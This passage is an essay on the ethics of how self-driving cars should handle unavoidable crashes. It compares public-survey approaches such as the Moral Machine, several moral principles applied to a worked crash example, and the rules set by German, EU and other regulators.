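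One proposal is to turn public judgements into a rule that people can read. Participants compare actions in short scenarios where two duties conflict. A program then searches for a rule that selects all the preferred actions and none of the rejected ones. For example, when a patient refuses medicine, a robot carer's rule has it call a doctor if the refusal would cause any harm, or if the patient would lose a substantial benefit and the call would only slightly reduce their autonomy. A comparable rule for cars might put pedestrians before passengers unless that would cause at least two extra deaths. Anyone could read such a rule and object to it before a car followed it. But the method needs one preferred action for each scenario, so where people disagree, somebody first has to use another rule to combine their judgements.

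The Moral Machine researchers want policy experts to decide the rules, not a referendum. In their view, experts should know what the public thinks and might use it to break a tie. This is a smaller role for public opinion than their critics sometimes suggest.

Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong. Even a lopsided vote on abortion or capital punishment doesn't settle whether the practice is right. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, thinks human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of how self-interested creatures can cooperate, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of simulating the psychology. If he is right, a network trained on people's verdicts copies an imperfect solution when a better one may be available.

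Some of the public's preferences are also discriminatory, such as the Moral Machine players' preference for saving people of higher status. A developer can leave that preference out, but needs a reason that doesn't come from the survey. Public opinion would then have authority only within limits set by something else. Defenders of public choice can accept this, because democracies already have constitutions that protect people's rights from the majority.

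People often answer questions about a car's values without knowing much about the car. Moral Machine players, for example, don't have to know how well it can recognise a child or how swerving affects its grip. Awad and colleagues concede in their proposal that the public may be biased or swayed by irrelevant details. They reply with the philosopher John Dewey's view that ordinary people can contribute usefully to politics if someone explains the issues clearly. That is a good argument for asking better questions, but it doesn't make the answers to poor ones reliable. The question matters a lot, as Bigman and Gray showed by adding an equal-treatment option.

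These objections are stronger against surveys than against democracy. A parliament that passes a bad rule still has some authority, because it had to hear arguments first and voters can remove it. Nobody elected the Moral Machine's players, and the people the cars would hit can't appeal against their answers. Averaging those answers would also make some minorities lose more than their share of disputes. A survey is therefore good evidence for a legislature to consider, but it shouldn't replace the legislature's decision.

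### Four principles and one crash

A legislature would still need some way to judge which rule is better, and moral principles offer one. Contissa and colleagues describe a case in which two of the main principles conflict. In a slightly adapted version, a car can't stop in time. If it stays on course, it will hit a pedestrian on the road, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, it will hit three people on the pavement, each with a 60 per cent chance of dying. Its passenger is safe either way, so the ethical knob makes no difference. The last column of the table lowers each bystander's chance of dying to 20 per cent, to distinguish two principles that agree in the original case.

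| Principle | Three bystanders at 60% each | Three bystanders at 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Stay (0.9 expected deaths against 1.8) | Swerve (0.6 against 0.9) |
| Don't redirect harm | Stay | Stay |
| Protect the worst-off | Swerve (highest risk 60% against 90%) | Swerve (20% against 90%) |
| Distribute risk fairly | Stay (0.675 against 0.75) | Swerve (0.25 against 0.675) |

The fair-distribution scores add the average risk to the four people in danger and the inequality of risk among them, with equal weights. These are the first two terms of the Munich planner's cost function.

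#### Minimise total harm

The principle of minimizing total deaths counts everyone equally, and an argument from self-interest also supports it. If you have the same chance of being any of the people in a crash, your risk of dying is lowest when total deaths are lowest. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to defend utilitarianism for society as a whole.

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, think the argument would also justify a lottery that hardly anyone would accept. The philosopher John Harris imagined this lottery, which kills a healthy person at random whenever their organs could save two or more patients. It would improve everyone's chance of survival, so the same reasoning supports it. A utilitarian can reply that the lottery would leave people living in fear. Bracanović uses that reply against cars that minimise deaths, since people might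 come to fear them too. The comparison seems strained, because cars would swerve onto pavements far less often than patients need organs.

Counting harm also requires deciding what to count. An article on the site of IEET, an ethics institute, discusses a calculation that treats the dead as identical "human units". If the car counts years of life lost instead, it will favour a child over the child's grandmother, so a rule that seemed neutral will discriminate by age.

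#### Don't redirect harm

Hübner and White would still have the car minimise harm, but forbid it to bring uninvolved people into a crash. The three people on the pavement are safe unless the car turns towards them, so under their rule it must stay on course even when swerving would kill fewer people. The rule makes the car more predictable, because other drivers know it won't suddenly leave its lane or mount the pavement.

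"Uninvolved" could mean anyone the car would miss if it stayed on course, or anyone who has good reason to feel safe from traffic, such as a customer in a roadside café. A motorist in the next lane is uninvolved only in the first sense. Hübner and White don't choose between these meanings, but a programmer would have to.

Contissa and colleagues question whether the distinction between doing harm and allowing it still applies when a car's response is programmed. A driver who freezes may have merely let people die, but a programmer who makes the car stay on course has chosen that result in advance. This is a serious objection to the first meaning of "uninvolved", but a weaker one to the second, which depends on what people can reasonably expect and not on what the car does.

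Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings and wants cars to have no rules for choosing one life over another. In this case, his proposal would also keep the car on course, or at least not make it swerve in order to save somebody. The state would not have to rank lives, but a car that can't stop would still take some path, and that path can affect who is harmed.

#### Protect the worst-off

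Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) uses John Rawls's idea of an original position, in which people agree on rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls thought they would choose maximin, which means making the worst outcome as good as possible. In the shared case, the worst risk anyone faces is the pedestrian's 90 per cent, which the car can avoid by swerving. One argument for maximin is that the pedestrian has a stronger complaint about a 90 per cent risk than any one bystander has about a 60 per cent risk.

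Contissa and colleagues find the result counterintuitive because someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would surely prefer that the car stay on course, which gives them a 22.5 per cent chance of dying, rather than swerve, which gives them a 45 per cent chance. They find maximin more plausible for injuries. If the choice were between paralysing one person's legs and making three people lose the use of one leg each, they see some reason to spread the harm, though they call even that debatable.

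The dispute depends on whether people in the original position should use probabilities. Harsanyi thought they should, and he seems to be right about crashes, because maximin ignores how many people are in danger. If a car following maximin had to hit either one person with a 90 per cent chance of dying or a hundred people with an 89 per cent chance each, it would hit the hundred, with 89 expected deaths instead of 0.9. Keeling also rejects Leben's proposal, in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Rawls was concerned with goods that everyone needs, and one of Keeling's doubts is whether a probability of survival is such a good, as survival itself clearly is.

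#### Distribute risk fairly

The Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous driving* presents the Munich planner as an alternative to choosing between all-or-nothing options. The planner's choice still depends on the weights. In the original case, an inequality weight above 1.5 would make the car swerve.

The car's choice also depends on who is included in the comparison. If the planner adds the passenger, who is safe on either path, inequality becomes 0.36 on both paths, and no weight on inequality can make the car swerve, even though the danger is the same. A designer could therefore decide the case without noticing, just by choosing whom to compare.

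Fair distribution is more useful over many trips, where counting deaths may not be enough. The Moral Machine researchers imagine that ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Twenty people die under either program, so a rule that minimises deaths favours neither. Someone who cares about fairness would probably choose the first, because it cuts deaths by at least three quarters in both groups, while the second saves 79 passengers but only one cyclist.

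The four principles also disagree less about everyday driving than about the crash. In the invented figures for overtaking a cyclist, passing at 1.5 metres rather than 1.2 leads to fewer deaths, a lower risk for whoever is worst off and less inequality. A strict ban on redirecting harm might still forbid the wider pass, since moving out increases the risk to the oncoming driver. But a ban that strict would forbid almost any movement within a lane, so its supporters would need to exempt small risks. If they did, all four principles would allow the wider pass. Such agreement depends on the numbers, but when the principles agree, a regulator doesn't have to choose between them.

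### A compromise that could differ by country

Himmelreich's view that society needs a political compromise looks reasonable. Most people could probably accept parts of several answers: no distinctions by sex or status, special protection for people who aren't in traffic, and minimising harm among everyone else. Owners might keep a limited power to favour themselves. Nobody would get a car that followed their own theory completely. The compromise could also bring back some of what it was meant to prevent, because each owner would still be tempted to favour themselves as much as the limit allows.

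Countries might compromise differently. The Moral Machine found three broad clusters of countries, and even those well prepared for self-driving cars disagree. Its researchers expect a rule that favours pedestrians who obey the signal to be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore, but think it could cause anger in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Setting values by region respects the people who live with the cars, but it can also build in local prejudice, such as a preference for people of high status. A uniform rule would give a poor pedestrian the same protection everywhere, but whoever wrote it would be deciding for places that disagree. An international minimum could rule out discrimination and leave local choice on matters where more than one answer is defensible, such as how much delay is acceptable to give a cyclist more room.

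When a car with regional values crosses a border, it could keep the values of the country where its owner lives or adopt those of the country it enters. Gogoll and Müller's game gives a reason to adopt the local values. Suppose country A requires impartial cars and country B allows self-protective ones. If cars kept their home settings, a visitor from B would have a risk of 7 on A's roads while residents had a risk of 8, and a visitor from A would have a risk of 11 in B. Drivers in A would soon want to register their cars in B.

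Local rules are also fairer to people outside the car. A cyclist in a border town shouldn't get less room because the car behind has a foreign number plate. Drivers entering another country already adjust to a new speed limit, and sometimes to driving on the other side of the road. Passengers would need a warning, because the change could raise their risk. The car should also finish overtaking before it switches to the new rules.

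How easily a car can switch values at a border depends on how the engineers built its moral module. With a planner like the Munich one, the car could load new weights. A network that learned its values from one country's verdicts has no separate weight to change, so the developer would have to train and test another version for the neighbouring country.

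## What do laws and official guidelines already settle?

German law requires driverless cars to put human life before animals and property, and forbids them to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics such as age. EU approval rules contain a similar ban, and both forbid a car to put its passengers ahead of people outside it. Neither settles whether a car should hit one person instead of three. Both also let manufacturers decide how to handle most small risks, apart from crude limits such as a minimum distance for passing cyclists.

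### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their 20 rules appear in the transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

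Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commissioners knew the rule could go wrong, for example if the damage caused an oil spill or cut off a city's electricity. They kept it because engineers could implement it and it would help in most cases.

Rule 9 deals with crashes that the car can't avoid:

- the car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution;
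- it must not offset victims against one another;
- general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable;
- people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries, but the Commission distinguishes them by when someone decides. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. That case concerned hijacked planes, whose passengers would be known. When a programmer writes a car's software, nobody knows who its victims will be. A program that reduces their number could therefore be in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but injures a few.

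This justification applies only if the program reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". In the earlier example of self-protective and impartial cars, a common rule that cuts everybody's risk from 10 to 8 per million meets the condition, but it wouldn't if it instead raised a solo driver's risk to 10.5. Read strictly, the condition would rule out many programs that save lives overall.

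The commissioners couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them. They thought it seemed reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest people, but called for further study. In rule 8, they also doubted that anyone could program a car to handle genuine dilemmas in a way that was beyond ethical question. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court can consider the circumstances afterwards and may find that the driver was not to blame. A programmer writing rules in advance can't consider those circumstances.

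Rule 8 also suggests a problem with training networks on people's verdicts. Someone who rates a driver's action as acceptable may mean only that they would forgive a frightened person for it. If a developer treats that rating as approval, every car in the fleet could be trained to do something the rater would only have excused.

### What became law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The government's bill, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required an accident-avoidance system that

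- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- considers the importance of whatever is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life given the highest priority;
- does not weigh lives further by personal characteristics when it must endanger one person or another.

The bill contains no list of personal characteristics. The Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples in its summary of the Act. Social status and a criminal record are not among them, but both are hard to classify as anything else.

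Parliament's statute omits the Commission's ban on offsetting victims and its protection for uninvolved people. It therefore leaves a conflict unsettled in the earlier case of a car that must hit either a pedestrian on the road or three people on the pavement. If swerving onto the pavement lowers the expected deaths, the statutory aim of reducing harm seems to favour it, but the Commission's rule on uninvolved people would probably forbid it, because the people on the pavement took no part in creating the danger.

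The treatment of passengers is clearer. The Commission thought nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, so it did not rank passengers below everyone else. The more detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026. Under these rules, if the car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not treat those people's protection as less important than the occupants'.

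The rule appears to prohibit setting the ethical knob above 0.5, which would give the passenger's life more weight than another person's. A setting below 0.5 is harder to judge, because the rule doesn't require equal treatment for passengers.

There may be few private owners to turn the knob anyway. The Act covers driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, and the government assumed in its bill that private citizens would not own them in the foreseeable future. If so, the "owner" in the dispute over values would usually be a taxi or delivery company. Driver-assistance systems, which require a human to supervise the car, fall outside these rules.

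The bill also affects the cyclist scene. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a safe state and may propose a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person who can approve it remotely. A car following a bicycle slowly can still continue lawfully, so it would have no reason to propose one. Suryana and colleagues' supervisor sent the car into the opposite lane because the driver had waited too long, which would be hard to reconcile with the bill on a road with a no-passing line.

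### What a network would have to unlearn

Players of the Moral Machine chose to spare the young about three times in four. German law forbids driverless cars from acting on that preference. The table shows how the German rules apply to all nine preferences from the survey.

| Preference | Position under the German rules |
|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Required |
| More people over fewer | The statute neither requires nor forbids it |
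| Young over old | Forbidden |
| People crossing legally | Unclear, because this is conduct and perhaps not a personal characteristic |
| People of higher status | Almost certainly forbidden |
| Fit people over large people | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Unclear, but the reverse is forbidden |
| Staying on course | The statute doesn't settle it |

The law is closer to the answers Bigman and Gray received when they let people choose equal treatment. A developer who trained a network on the Moral Machine's forced choices would have to keep at least four of the nine preferences out of the car.

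This is fairly easy with a readable model. The voting system built from the survey has a separate weight for each type of character, so its developers could give every human type the same weight and refit the model. Then only the number of people would count.

Keeping age out of the decision is harder when the network uses camera images. Even if the label "child" is removed from the training data, the network could infer age from height, walking style or a nearby school. The developer could add training examples in which only the person's age changes and the correct decision stays the same. A tester could then replace a child with an adult in simulation and check whether the car's decision changes.

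The car still needs to recognize children, because a child may run into the road without warning and a careful car slows down near one. This is lawful because the ban on using age concerns emergencies in which the car must endanger one person or another. Engineers could give information about age to a separate prediction module and withhold it from the module that compares harms. In an end-to-end network, they would have to test whether age influences the choice of whom to endanger, while keeping the child's and the adult's movements the same.

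Estimating harm creates another difficulty, because an impact that a 30-year-old survives may kill an 80-year-old. A car that used this fact to reduce expected deaths would protect the older person more, but it would be weighing people by age or physical constitution. The Munich planner avoids the problem by using the same harm curve for all pedestrians and cyclists, which makes its estimate less accurate.

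### EU rules

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics, and they forbid putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. They also say that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable road users are. A developer can treat cyclists as a vulnerable group without breaking the ban on weighing personal characteristics, since riding a bicycle isn't a personal characteristic in the way that age is. That ban is harder to reconcile with the vulnerability rule when the road users are children or elderly people.

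The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems in cars from most of its requirements, because vehicles come under separate type-approval law. But when the European Commission writes future vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These could require a manufacturer to document how much weight its car gives to a cyclist's safety and to a passenger's, but they don't specify what those weights should be.

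The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by a group of 14 experts, gives more specific but non-binding advice. It recommends that the danger automated cars pose to any category of road user, such as cyclists or passengers, should not exceed an appropriate benchmark based on conventional driving. This would apply to each new model and software update, so a manufacturer couldn't use one safe model to offset a more dangerous one.

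The experts also wanted cars to reduce existing inequalities, by comparing the harm that each group suffers with its time on the road. One way to measure this is

ratio = group's share of deaths / group's share of time on the road.

If cyclists account for 10 per cent of road time and 20 per cent of deaths, the ratio of their share of deaths to their share of road time is 2. The program in the earlier example cuts deaths from 80 passengers and 20 cyclists to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists. Cyclists' share of deaths would rise to 25 per cent and their ratio to 2.5, even though their deaths per hour of cycling would fall by three quarters. A regulator would have to decide which measure to use, because they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the program helps cyclists.

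The experts treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. They considered a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car had followed the ethical and legal principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. On this view, a car may not need a special crash module. The experts also warned that letting a car actively choose to collide with a specific person might be ethically and legally impermissible. That warning is a problem for the Ethical Decision Head.

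They were more flexible about traffic law. A car might break a rule for safety, for example by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through or crossing a line to keep a cyclist safe, but never for comfort or efficiency.

### Britain, the UN, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

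Neither of the Act's two aims guarantees that every group will be safer. If a program killed 1 passenger and 24 cyclists where ordinary cars had killed 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, total deaths would fall by three quarters, but more cyclists would die. This program would break the EU experts' rule on categories. British ministers could include a similar rule in their statement, though the Act's aims don't require one.

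UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. This rule is sensible for most emergencies, but it doesn't apply to dilemmas in which avoiding one collision means causing another. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has since turned to broader rules for driverless systems.

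In voluntary guidance issued in 2016, the US federal road safety agency asked manufacturers to consider how their cars would resolve ethical conflicts. It dropped the topic from its 2017 guidance. Federal vehicle safety standards cover equipment and crash protection and don't rank potential victims.

China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on automated driving in July 2025. They emphasise human life, safety and fairness, but guidelines have less force than the German and EU bans.

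### Should a legislature decide?

Legal theorist Pődör and vehicle engineer Lakatos argue in *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) that every automated car embodies values, even one that only brakes. If a company's engineers choose those values, private individuals decide whose life takes priority in a crisis. Pődör and Lakatos add that a company is less exposed to the consequences than an ordinary driver and can lobby for rules that suit it. They conclude that society's representatives should at least set the basic principles, within a public framework that includes auditing and certification.

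This is a strong argument against leaving the matter to manufacturers, but it gives less guidance on what legislators should decide. Pődör and Lakatos expect laws mostly to prohibit certain choices rather than prescribe them, because legal systems are reluctant to approve the killing of an innocent person. The German statute fits this description. Pődör and Lakatos also recognise that rigid rules can be dangerous. For example, a law that forbids a car to sacrifice anyone could prevent it from swerving to save five people.

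They think people are more likely to accept even a tragic result if the car followed publicly agreed principles. That is plausible, but they offer no data, and the 2016 surveys on buying self-driving cars suggest that even a law with democratic authority can make people less willing to buy the cars it governs.

Pődör and Lakatos also argue that cars can't reliably detect many of the facts a moral rule would need, such as who is vulnerable or who caused the danger. This weakens the case for detailed rules about crashes, but it matters less for rules about passing distance and speed, which a car can follow without knowing anyone's age or who is at fault. The public control they argue for is therefore most practical in ordinary driving, although they mostly discuss emergencies.

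One paper classifies self-driving cars as high-risk under the AI Act, with strict duties for manufacturers. This overlooks the special treatment of vehicles, but it doesn't damage the paper's main argument. The Act doesn't give the right answer to any dilemma, as the paper points out.

### Small risks

Traffic law already distributes some small risks among road users. Since 2020, German drivers overtaking a cyclist have had to leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. A self-driving car in Germany therefore may not pass at 1.2 metres, even if its moral-reasoning network rates that distance as best, and it has to wait where the road is too narrow to leave the legal gap.

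A minimum distance doesn't determine how much more room the car should leave, or how much extra danger to an oncoming driver is acceptable in return. The official principles can also conflict, as they do in the earlier invented example of passing a cyclist at 1.2 or 1.5 metres. The wider pass reduces total harm, as the German statute requires of the accident-avoidance system. But it raises the risk to oncoming drivers, so it doesn't meet the Ethics Commission's condition for programs that minimise victims.

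The EU experts' test depends on what human drivers do now. Suppose human drivers cause 1.5 cyclist deaths and 0.5 oncoming-driver deaths per million passes. The wider pass causes 0.6 oncoming-driver deaths per million, so it would fail if the test covered only this manoeuvre. It could succeed if the test covered all driving, because the same car might protect other drivers better at junctions. The experts compare whole categories of road user, which suggests that the test covers all driving, but a regulator would still need to choose the benchmark and collect enough data to apply it.

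German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves. The bill's list includes position, speed, acceleration and software version. It doesn't specifically include the other trajectories the planner considered or the weights it used to reject them. The listed data could show how close the car came to a cyclist, but an investigator would need the manufacturer's help to find out what the car gained by not leaving more room.
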